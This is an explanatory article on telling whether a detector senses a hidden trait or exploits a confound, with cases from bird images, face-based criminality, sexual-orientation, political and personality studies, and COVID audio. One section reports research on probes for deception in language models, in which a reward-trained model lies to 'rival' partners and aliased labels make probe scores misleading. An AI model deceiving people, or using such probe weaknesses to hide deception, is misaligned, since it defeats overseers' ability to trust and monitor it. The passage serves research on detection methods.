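# How to tell whether a model detects a hidden trait or exploits a confound

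## What a detection claim asserts, and how a confound can produce the same score

A detector is any model or procedure that outputs a score for whether a hidden property, called the target trait, is present. The target trait is something nobody can observe directly, such as an infection behind a cough, a criminal tendency behind a face, or an intent to deceive behind a language model's answer. To build a detector, researchers collect labeled examples, train a model to predict the labels, and report how often it labels new examples correctly.

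The reported score is often high, but a model can get the same score by picking up something that merely correlated with the trait in the researchers' data. Suppose the sick people coughed into a hospital's microphones and the healthy people into their own phones. A model that can tell the microphones apart will score as well as one that can detect infection. The microphone is then a confound, which is something other than the target trait that correlates with the label in the data and can produce a high score by itself. A shortcut is a decision rule that works only because of a confound and fails once the confound is gone.

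### Three claims behind one number

Take a detector that labels 90% of a set of cough recordings correctly. Readers tend to hear three different claims in that number:

- Predictability: the label is predictable from the recordings in this dataset.
- Basis: the prediction rests on the target trait, here on something that infection does to the sound of a cough.
- Transfer: the detector will work on other people, recorded elsewhere.

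The 90% score supports the predictability claim. Without further evidence, it does not support the claims about basis and transfer, and either of those can be true without the other. A detector may respond to infection and still fail in a noisy clinic, so a failed transfer does not refute the basis claim. A detector that relies on a confound may also work almost everywhere. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a grass detector would find plenty of cows in a country absent from its training data.

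Researchers often move from a predictive claim to a causal one. *Prediction or causality?*, a scoping review of observational research, found that 14 of the 47 studies that set out only to predict an outcome went on to interpret their predictors as causes. Many of them suggested changing a predictor to improve the patient's prognosis, which makes sense only if the predictor helps cause the outcome.

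### What the scores measure

Most detectors output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a case. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the trait that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the trait that it flags. The false positive rate matters most when the trait is rare. If 100 people out of 10,000 have the trait, a detector with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags about 495 people and correctly flags at most 100.

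Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A value near 0 means the detector ranks the cases almost perfectly backwards. None of these measures shows why the positive cases scored higher.

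When the subject is an AI system, the detector is often a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a neural network's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers the network computes while it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer, W and b are weights learned in training, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from h. But Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may reach that accuracy by using a feature that only correlates with the property, and that the network may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can even score well through its own capacity to learn, which researchers measure with control tasks that assign labels at random.

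### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Its simplest demonstration is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once location no longer matched the category.

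Testing on new pictures with the same layout is in-distribution testing. Researchers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is still the usual way to evaluate a model. It catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot catch a shortcut, because a random split puts the confound in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data.

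The problem is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, told to them in a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in wall colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for odour.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 have some trait. A visible cue matches the trait in 95% of the group: 475 people have both, 475 have neither, 25 have only the trait, and 25 have only the cue. Detector A uses only the cue. Detector B responds to the trait itself, but noisily, and is right 75% of the time whether or not the cue is present.

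| People tested | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% | 75% |
| The 950 whose cue and trait agree | 100% | 75% |
| The 50 whose cue and trait disagree | 0% | 75% |
| A new population where the cue is independent of the trait | 50% | 75% |

By the basis claim, only B detects the trait. But A scores higher under the standard procedure, which tests both on people held out at random. In a sample of 200, the cue matches the trait in 190 people on average, so A averages 190 correct and B averages 150. Testing 200,000 people from the same source would measure A's 95% accuracy more precisely, but A would still lead by about 20 percentage points.

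Giving a model both signals does not help, because the most accurate yes-or-no rule on this dataset is still to do exactly what A does. The cue multiplies the odds of the trait by 19 (95 to 5), and a positive reading from B multiplies them by 3 (75 to 25), so the cue outweighs the reading whenever the two conflict. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favors A. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists this among the reasons models learn shortcuts, which they tend to do when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

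A correlation between a detector's output and the cue does not show that the detector uses the cue. B does not use the cue, yet it flags 72.5% of the people who have it and 27.5% of those who don't, because the cue is correlated with the trait. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* likewise treats a plain association between predictions and confound as insufficient evidence that the confound drives the predictions.

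The small group of 50 reveals that A relies on the cue. Without them, cue and trait would agree in everyone, and A would score 100%, the same as a model that detected the trait perfectly. No test on such data, however large, could show whether a model was detecting the trait or using the cue.

### The same example in photographs

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a close version of this with bird pictures. They pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, so that the background matched the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images. Only 56 of those images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

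So the network was neither A nor B. A detector that used only the background would have scored close to zero on the mismatched images. Real detectors usually rely on a mixture of cues like this, and the average score is a poor measure of how much they rely on each. When Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights, the average fell to 95.7% and the worst-group score to 21.3%. When they stopped training early, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. The averages differ by less than four points, while the worst-group scores range from moderate to nearly as low as detector A's.

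*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) shows how much the few mismatched images help. Removing them from the training set lowered the accuracy of standard training from 93.6% to 68.4% overall and from 74.9% to 33.4% on the worst group. The overall figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who weight the groups by their share of the training data, because this paper counts each test image equally. Accuracy also fell sharply for most methods that other researchers had designed to counter such cues, because those methods need mismatched examples. One method's accuracy on the worst group fell from 90.7% to 15.1%.

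Roder and Schweighofer reached 95.1% overall without any mismatched originals by cutting out the birds and pasting them onto other backgrounds. To create these missing cases, they had to know already which part of the picture was supposed to count. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, without training it on the task, and instructed it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group. Some of that gap may come from harder birds rather than the background, so the gap is weaker evidence than the comparison with and without the mismatched images.

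### When cue and trait never disagree

In the limiting case, the trait label and the confound label agree on every example. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a paper on detecting deception in language models. In this experiment, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its instructions. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for therefore always match. A probe fitted only on those conversations is equally a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer, since the two fits are the same calculation on the same numbers.

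The difference appears only with rivals, where the two labels are opposites. Reward training had taught one version of Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely in conversations with rivals, which it did on every trial tested. On activations from those trials, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 as a truth detector, and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

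A reader who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth, so a confound can make a trait look absent as well as present. The comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. Because the bit appears in the prompt, that probe may also be detecting a leftover copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. The argument about labels doesn't depend on either point.

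A second result is even closer to the case of the 1,000 people. Jayabahu tested two probes for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted on the system prompt under test and the other on a reference prompt. Both classified held-out ally conversations with 100% accuracy. On the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. No one could have predicted from the ally data which probe would score higher on the rival conversations.

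### Whether a cue counts as a confound depends on the claim

Whether the background in a picture of a bird is a spurious feature depends on the task, not on anything in the pixels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would become the relevant feature and the birds' appearance the spurious one.

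The same distinction applies to photographs of people. Suppose a model predicts some trait X from portraits by using grooming, such as beards, make-up and glasses. Grooming is a sound basis for the claim that the photo predicts X, but it is a confound if the claim is that facial bone structure reveals X. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) argues along these lines about a well-known study of dating-site photographs. It accepts the study's accuracy figures but disputes the conclusions that the computer detects features humans cannot and that the differences it picks up come from hormone exposure before birth. It argues against the second conclusion partly by questioning whether the photographs show a difference in face shape at all, since grooming, choice of photo, lighting and camera angle could all have contributed.

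In many diseases, patients move more during a brain scan than healthy people do, and the movement leaves traces in the image. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, argue that a diagnostic tool may fairly use those traces, because future patients will move as well. They would still want to know whether the scan predicts the disease better than movement alone, which is much cheaper to measure. But the same traces are a confound if the claim is about how the disease affects the brain. If one hospital happened to recruit most of the patients, a model that recognises that hospital's scanner is useless both for diagnosis and for studying the disease's effects on the brain.

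In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for that. A broader sense, covering any cue that coincides with the label, is more useful for judging a detector, because the score is the same whatever made them coincide. Machine-learning researchers mostly don't use the causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that did. Far more called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected that it was harmful, or that a human would not have used it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer or user wanted and is rarely a property of the data.

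The choice of claim does seem to be a matter of taste, but once somebody claims that the detector uses bone structure, an experiment can test whether it depends on beards. The claim has to be stated before the experiment. Otherwise its defenders can say "bone structure" in the headline and, when someone asks about beards, fall back on the weaker claim that the photo predicts the trait.

### Which evidence answers which question

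- An in-distribution score: is the label predictable in this dataset?
- Matched groups, and predictors that see only the confound: how much of the score could the confounds that somebody thought to measure produce by themselves?
- Changes to the input that leave the trait alone: does the detector's output follow the cue?
- Transfer tests, on data gathered in a different way: does the detector still work there?
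- Control tasks: how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning?
- Interventions on activations: does the model use the information that the probe reads?
- Checks on the label: did the people marked as having the trait have it?

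## Traits read from photographs of faces

Most researchers who try to predict a trait from a face use photographs taken for another purpose, such as identity cards, mugshots or dating profiles. These photographs are easy to get in large numbers. But photographs of people with the trait usually come from different sources than photographs of people without it, and the source affects the picture. For example, mugshots and the portraits on a law firm's website differ in camera, lighting and the expression expected of the subject.

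### Criminality

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defended an experiment they had posted online in November 2016. They had collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. The 1,126 photographs of "non-criminals" came from the web. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", 330 came from police notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face, converted it to greyscale, evened out the brightness and trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a convolutional neural network, labeled 89.51% of held-out faces correctly, with an AUROC of 0.954.

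Every criminal's photo came from the police and every non-criminal's came from the web, so a photo's source always predicts its label. Jayabahu described the same perfect aliasing in language models. It is impossible to tell from the 89.51% accuracy whether the network detected criminality or the source of the photo.

Wu and Zhang tested some rival explanations and complained that their critics ignored this. In one test, they randomly assigned the two labels to the same faces and repeated the whole experiment. Average accuracy fell to 48%. They argued that if the network had reached 89.51% accuracy by memorizing quirks of a small dataset, it should have been able to separate the randomly labeled faces too.

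The test with shuffled labels is a fair argument against overfitting, because it shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when there is nothing to find, but it doesn't rule out confounding. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with the source of the photographs as well as with criminality. Afterwards, about half the police photographs carry each label, and so do about half the web photographs. A network that recognised police photographs perfectly would therefore score about 50%, as would one that recognised criminals perfectly.

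Wu and Zhang tried random labels within the criminal set, but a more informative test would have been to train a network to distinguish the set's two sources, the wanted notices and the city police department. Photos from both are labeled criminal, so if a network could tell them apart, that would suggest that something about the source remains in the cropped faces.

They also worried that the network might recognise cameras, so they added random noise to the pictures to mask any trace a particular camera leaves. At the highest noise level the network still reached 76.88%, compared with 61% for calling every man a non-criminal. Classifiers that used only the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, reached 77% to 79% at the same noise level. So camera traces probably don't explain the whole result. But the sitter's expression could still be a confound, because it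 moves the landmarks and noise doesn't remove it.

Facial expression is a plausible confound. The angle from the tip of the nose to the two corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller on average in the criminal set than in the non-criminal set, and the upper lip was 23.4% more curved. A slight smile widens the mouth and straightens the upper lip, so critics suggested that the classifier was separating smiling men from unsmiling ones. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look. They had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones. They also explained that the criminals' pictures were government-issued portraits, while most of the others were taken by organisations such as estate agencies and law firms for their websites. This difference supports much of the critics' argument, because a man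 who poses for his firm's website has a reason to look relaxed.

They conceded more openly on social class, saying that they had no data on it and expected their classifiers to do worse if they could control for it. They also called it "a serious oversight" to have taken court convictions at face value, and they opposed any practical use of the method.

One of their checks came close to a negative control, a test on cases that lack the trait but share the suspected confound. They photographed ten male students four times each in different surroundings and found that the classifiers' outputs were consistent more than 83% of the time. They did not report how many students the classifiers labeled criminal.

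#### The base-rate calculation

Some journalists had read the 89% as the chance that a flagged man is a criminal. Wu and Zhang corrected them with Bayes' rule, using 0.36% as the crime rate in China. Among 100,000 men, 360 would then be criminals, and a classifier with a true positive rate of 89% would flag 320 of them. With a false positive rate of 7%, it would also flag 6,975 of the other 99,640. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is therefore 320 in 7,295:

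P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.39%

The arithmetic is right, but both error rates come from the disputed photographs. If the network only separates police portraits from website portraits, then it flags 89% of the police portraits and 7% of the website portraits. If everyone had the same kind of portrait, it would flag criminals and non-criminals equally often, and a flagged man's chance of being a criminal would be 0.36%, the same as anybody else's. Even the low figure of 4.39% therefore depends on assuming that a flag makes a man about twelve times as likely to be a criminal.

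#### Mugshots against everything else

In 2020 Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy in a peer-reviewed journal, using 5,000 mugshots and 5,000 other portraits. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, examined how the two had built their dataset. They found four differences that coincide completely with the labels:

- Source: all the "criminal" pictures came from one mugshot collection of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and all the "non-criminal" pictures from five other collections.
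- Camera: the "criminal" pictures were photographs of printed photographs, all taken with one camera model. The others were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras.
- File format: the "criminal" pictures were PNG files, which lose no detail in compression, and the others were JPG files, which do.
- Greyscale: the mugshots were greyscale from the start, while Hashemi and Hall converted the others from colour.

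Hashemi and Hall converted all the pictures to greyscale at 128 by 128 pixels to make the two halves of the dataset look more alike, but differences remained. There were also 204 women among the "criminals" and 1,273 among the "non-criminals". A rule that called every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been right about 61% of the time.

Hashemi and Hall knew that the two halves of the dataset came from different sources, but thought this might have helped the classifier only slightly. While Bowyer and colleagues' paper was under review, one of the two told Bowyer's group that Hashemi and Hall had agreed with the journal to retract their study.

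To show how easily a classifier can separate photo collections, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 NIST mugshots and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. They reduced each picture to counts of edge directions in small patches and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 60% of the pictures. It labeled 95.86% of the rest correctly. That result alone is as ambiguous as the 97%, because the mugshots are again all in one class. For a more informative test, they ran the same classifier on 689 pictures from a third collection, FERET, and it labeled 63% of them criminal, although the subjects presumably include almost no convicted criminals.

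The demonstration doesn't rule out that Hashemi and Hall's network, which may have been more sophisticated, learned something the simple classifier missed. But Hashemi and Hall could have run the same check on their own network, and without it the 97% is no evidence that the network detects criminality.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any machine-learning paper on labelling images if the images for each label come from a different source. This rule is useful well beyond research on crime. In a popular dataset for detecting family relationships from faces, the two faces in each related pair came from the same photograph. Other researchers showed that comparing only the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces, beat several published algorithms.

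The rule would have stopped both criminality studies, but the word "fully" makes it too narrow. In Sagawa and colleagues' bird pictures, the background matched the type of bird only 95% of the time, yet this still badly misled a network.

For researchers who still want to look for criminality in faces, Bowyer and colleagues suggest photographing pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. Twins share their genes and usually much of their upbringing, so a positive result would be hard to explain away. A negative result would be less informative, because a gene that affected both face and behaviour would be the same in both twins. Another option is to crop pairs of similar-looking people from the same group photograph, which keeps the camera, lighting and file format the same. Bowyer and colleagues would also keep the test pictures sealed, so nobody could adjust a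 classifier until it happened to do well on them.

Some evidence comes from human judges. An early Cornell study asked people to tell mugshots from campus photographs of students, so it has the same flaw as the machine-learning studies. A later Cornell study took its photographs from a single source, and Bowyer and colleagues report that accuracy was low but above chance. The later study concluded that context other than the face probably drove many of the judgements.

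#### What the label means

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that "criminal" is not a coherent label for a face. They imagine five photographs of one person: before thinking about crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to decide which of these to label "criminal". Labeling all five implies that people are born criminal and that their faces show it. Starting with a later photograph implies that forming the intention, committing the crime or being convicted changes the face. What counts as a crime also varies by place and time. Marijuana use, for example, is illegal under US federal law but not under the laws of some states.

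This is a good argument against the claim that criminality shows in the face, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that convictions correlate with something in the face. If courts treat some faces more harshly, a detector could predict convictions even from perfectly standardised photographs, but it would be detecting how courts react to faces. Wu and Zhang implicitly acknowledge this when they say that good training data requires verdicts that don't depend on the looks of the accused. Some of the people they labelled criminals hadn't even been convicted, since 330 were wanted suspects. Hashemi and Hall's mugshots don't establish convictions either, because US police take mugshots at arrest, whether or not a conviction follows.

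### Sexual orientation

Calling Bullshit disputed the conclusions of a 2018 study of dating-site photographs by Wang and Kosinski. They reported that a neural network could judge sexual orientation from a face better than people can. They used 35,326 pictures of white Americans whose profiles stated whether they were looking for men or women. They fed the faces to VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise individuals, and trained a simple classifier on its output. Given one picture each of a gay person and a straight person, the classifier correctly identified the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five pictures per person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%.

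The gay and straight users came from the same kind of source and had labeled themselves, so the main objections to the criminality studies don't apply here. Few critics doubt that the label can be predicted from the photographs. But Wang and Kosinski also argued that the prediction is based on differences in facial structure between gay and straight people, in line with a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

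Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, noticed more ordinary differences between the study's averaged faces. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, the average lesbian did not, and the average gay man wore glasses. Their survey of 8,000 Americans, with 77 yes/no questions about appearance and habits, confirmed these patterns. It also found that straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than same-sex attracted men to have prominent facial hair. Wang and Kosinski had suggested a hormonal cause for gay men's fainter beards, but the survey found no such gap in one group of men in their forties, which fits fashion better than hormones.

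A few of these survey answers predicted women's orientation about as well as the network did. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and flipping a coin if both or neither do, is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70%, compared with 71% for the network. So presentation could account for the network's whole score on women, but the survey can't show that it did, because the respondents were not the women in the photographs. The essay gives no equivalent figure for men, on whom the network did better.

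Camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. The averaged face of the straight men differed from that of the gay men in the same way. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower and straight women tend to hold it higher, their pictures will show the pattern that the hormone theory predicts.

In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang count the match with the hormone theory as support for their findings, but it supports the camera explanation just as well. Their other replies are better. The classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures. VGG-Face had learned to recognise the same person across different pictures, which should make it less sensitive to temporary changes. Using only the outline of the face, the classifier was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% for women.

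Agüera y Arcas and colleagues respond that people choose their Facebook pictures too, and that VGG-Face is less robust than this suggests. Classifiers trained on its output distinguished smiling from neutral faces 92% of the time and identified faces turned to the right without error in 576 test images. In an earlier study, human judges identified gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% for pictures posted by the men's friends.

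Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but say the threat to privacy would remain even if grooming explained all of the classifier's accuracy. They are right, since a hostile government doesn't need to know why a prediction works. But the size of the threat depends on the setting. They calculate that if 70 men out of 1,000 are gay, 47 of the classifier's 100 highest-scoring men would be gay. Like Wu and Zhang's 4.39%, this figure assumes that the classifier would be as accurate elsewhere as it was on the study's own pictures.

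#### Leuner's replication

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) repeated the experiment with 20,910 new dating-site photographs from many countries. The table shows AUROCs for one picture per person, except for the survey row, which uses no pictures.

| What the prediction used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski: network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski: human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
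| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues: seven survey answers | – | 0.70 |
| Leuner: network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner: positions of facial landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner: face blurred to 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

For the result in the last row, Leuner shrank each face to a grid of five by five pixels, which leaves no nose or jawline to measure. A classifier trained on these grids did as well as one trained on 83 facial landmarks. Brightness and colour therefore carry a lot of information about the label, and Leuner could not say why. He mentions makeup, studio lighting and photo editing, but also a possible biological difference in the brightness of the face. The result doesn't show that face shape is irrelevant, because the landmark classifier did equally well without any colour information. The grid may also keep some coarse features, such as a dark beard.

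Leuner also mentions, but gives too little attention to, the possibility that dating sites compress pictures differently. All the pictures of straight people came from one general dating site. Of the pictures of gay people he downloaded, 90% of the men's and 93% of the women's came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. If the final sample kept these proportions, a classifier that recognised only the site would be right about 95% of the time. Leuner's classifiers scored far lower, so they can't have recognised the site reliably, but even a weak signal of the site could produce an AUROC of 0.68. The dataset technically satisfies Bowyer and colleagues' rule because a few of the gay users came from the general site. Leuner could have compared gay and straight users within that site, where he had downloaded 11,030 pictures of gay men and 5,951 of gay women.

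He also tested the effects of grooming and pose. When he balanced the male groups for facial hair, the network's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.68, and balancing for glasses gave the same figure, so neither facial hair nor glasses alone explains the result. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation.

Leuner also tested two portraits each of three people, who had changed their glasses, facial hair or makeup and the camera angle between pictures. All three of his models gave both pictures of each person the same label. He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, but that assumes that both labels are equally likely and that the models are independent, although they learned from the same photographs. A model that called everyone straight would also pass. Six pictures of three people are too few to support his conclusion that the models are "invariant" to such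 changes.

The replication also supports the hormone theory less than its headline suggests. Leuner replicated the predictability of the label, but not the facial pattern that was supposed to explain it. The outline of the face, which Wang and Kosinski had relied on, was among the best predictors in their data but among the worst in his, where the eyes did best. His sample was more diverse, which may explain some of the difference.

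Kosinski and Wang list one other successful replication, by Dawei Wang in 2022. Its title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, emphasizes how people present themselves. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more generally that such research strips social phenomena of their context. Context matters a great deal on a dating site, because people choose pictures to attract the partners they want.

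### Political orientation

Researchers can avoid these problems by taking the photographs themselves. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) did this in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, with 591 people recruited at a private US university. The participants shaved any facial hair, took off their jewelry and wiped their faces until no makeup came off. They pulled back their hair, put on a black T-shirt and looked straight into the same camera with a neutral expression. They also answered five questions about their politics.

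The researchers used a face-recognition network to convert each face into 256 numbers, then predicted each person's politics from those numbers with a model fitted to everyone else. After they removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the predictions correlated with people's answers at r = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30), which is about 5% of the variation. An earlier study of a million social-media pictures had reached 72% accuracy in paired comparisons, which Kosinski and colleagues convert to r = 0.38. By the same conversion, 0.22 is about 63%. The drop could be due to the removal of makeup and beards, but it could also be because the new study had far fewer faces to learn from.

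They report a similar figure for human judges, r = 0.21, but it is much less reliable. It is the correlation for the average judgement of 11 people, calculated on the 145 faces that had enough ratings, and it is the highest value in a noisy series. Single judgements had a correlation of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

A better check used official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the US, the UK and Canada. The model trained on the laboratory photographs predicted their party with a correlation of 0.13. This is small, but makeup and lighting can hardly explain it, because the model could learn little about them from the laboratory photographs. Kosinski and colleagues note that voters on the left and right may prefer different-looking candidates, which is a general problem with using politicians.

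Compared with the dating-site studies, this is much stronger evidence that the trait is correlated with something in the face itself, though it's unclear what. Conservatives had slightly larger lower faces, but this feature alone predicted little (r = 0.11). The model's predictions depended partly on the eyebrows, which people can shape in ways that a face wipe doesn't undo. The study coded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, so it didn't control for differences in ancestry within each group. It also didn't control for social class, which can affect health and weight as well as politics.

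Kosinski and colleagues describe the link as one with "inherent facial characteristics", but the possible mechanisms they list are broader. People may treat someone differently because of their face, and this may shape their politics. Genes or upbringing may affect both the face and politics. Political attitudes may also go with habits, such as diet and drinking, that change the face over time. The experiment can't show which of these explains the link. The participants were also mostly liberal and in their early twenties, so it is unclear how well the correlation of 0.22 would hold in the general population.

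### Personality and pay

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,909 business-school graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. They then used these scores to predict the graduates' careers. In their first jobs, men in the most "desirable" fifth of scores earned 8.4% more than men in the least desirable fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8%. "Desirable" here means the combination of scores that best predicted pay. Controlling for race, age, attractiveness, school and features of the picture such as blur, glasses and smiling reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women.

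The scores do predict the kinds of jobs people get, but not exactly what they earn. The data provider estimates salaries from job title, company, location, experience and seniority, so two graduates who match on all of these get the same figure even if their actual pay differs.

Whether the scores measure personality is less clear. The LinkedIn users didn't take a personality test. The algorithm's developers had trained it on pictures and questionnaires submitted by volunteers, and in their validation sample the scores correlated with the questionnaires at between 0.14 and 0.36. Guenzel and colleagues point out that ratings by people's peers don't do much better, at 0.30 to 0.41. But if you square the photo scores' correlations, the self-reported trait accounts for only 2% to 13% of the variation in a score. The other 87% to 98% could be what predicts careers. If only the part related to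 personality predicted them, each trait would have to be about three to seven times as strongly related to careers as its photo score is.

The study controls for smiling and blur in the LinkedIn pictures, but not in the volunteers' pictures that the algorithm learned from. If conscientious volunteers sent in more formal portraits, the algorithm may have learned to give formal portraits higher conscientiousness scores. Guenzel and colleagues show that the scores barely change between LinkedIn pictures and school-directory pictures taken on average eight years earlier, so chance features of a single photograph are unlikely to explain them. But ancestry, grooming habits and the effects of a wealthy childhood can also last for eight years, and the study does not control for family background.

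The best evidence that the model detects personality is that some of its results match questionnaire research. In both, for example, conscientiousness is associated with attending a higher-ranked school and extraversion with a lower-ranked one. The match is only partial. Agreeableness predicts a better school for men and a worse one for women, and existing research also disagrees about the direction of this link.

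In the 2026 version of their paper, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues add that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and earn more when they do. This is harder to explain by general advantages such as a wealthy family, which should help in most occupations. But employers' reactions to faces could produce the same pattern. If recruiters prefer outgoing-looking people for sales jobs, a score for looking outgoing will predict success in sales whether or not those people are outgoing.

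*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says its writer "was impressed" by the paper. Gizmodo called it "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim* mentions that the 2020 paper behind the algorithm is on a list of about two dozen "ML-laundered" papers. A direct test would be to give a sample of the graduates a personality questionnaire. If the photo scores predicted careers just as well among people with the same questionnaire results, the scores would mostly be measuring something other than personality.

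## Matched groups and predictors that use only the confound

Kosinski and colleagues dealt with makeup and beards by photographing everyone the same way. Researchers working with existing data can't do that, so they have to look for confounds statistically, and they can look only for those that somebody recorded.

The simplest check is to train a predictor only on the suspected confound and compare its score with the detector's. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did something close to this when they guessed women's sexual orientation from seven survey answers. If the predictor scores as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that it detects the trait. But this result doesn't show that the detector uses the confound. In the example of the 1,000 people, the cue alone scores higher than detector B, which doesn't use the cue.

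Researchers can distinguish the two by matching. They sort people into groups with the same value of the confound, then keep equal numbers with and without the trait in each group. Of the 500 people who have the cue, 475 have the trait and 25 don't, so they keep those 25 and a random 25 of the 475. They also keep 25 people with the trait and 25 without it from the 500 who lack the cue. Among the 100 people who remain, the cue carries no information about the trait. Detector A, which uses only the cue, is now right 50% of the time, while B is still right 75% of the time.

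However, matching discards 900 of the 1,000 people, and with 100 left, the margin of error on B's score is about 8 percentage points either way. The matched score is also a poor guide to how a detector would do in ordinary use, because half of the remaining people have a cue that disagrees with their trait, compared with 5% of the original group. Researchers can instead stratify, which means scoring the detector separately within each group. That keeps everyone, but the two groups of 25 still limit the precision.

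### COVID-19 from speech and coughs

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of people speaking, breathing or coughing. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers that had reported evidence that this was possible by July 2022, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study for the UK government, with 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive on a PCR test. Each person read a sentence aloud, exhaled sharply three times and coughed. The best classifier, a neural network that used the spoken sentence, had an AUROC of 0.846 on people held out at random.

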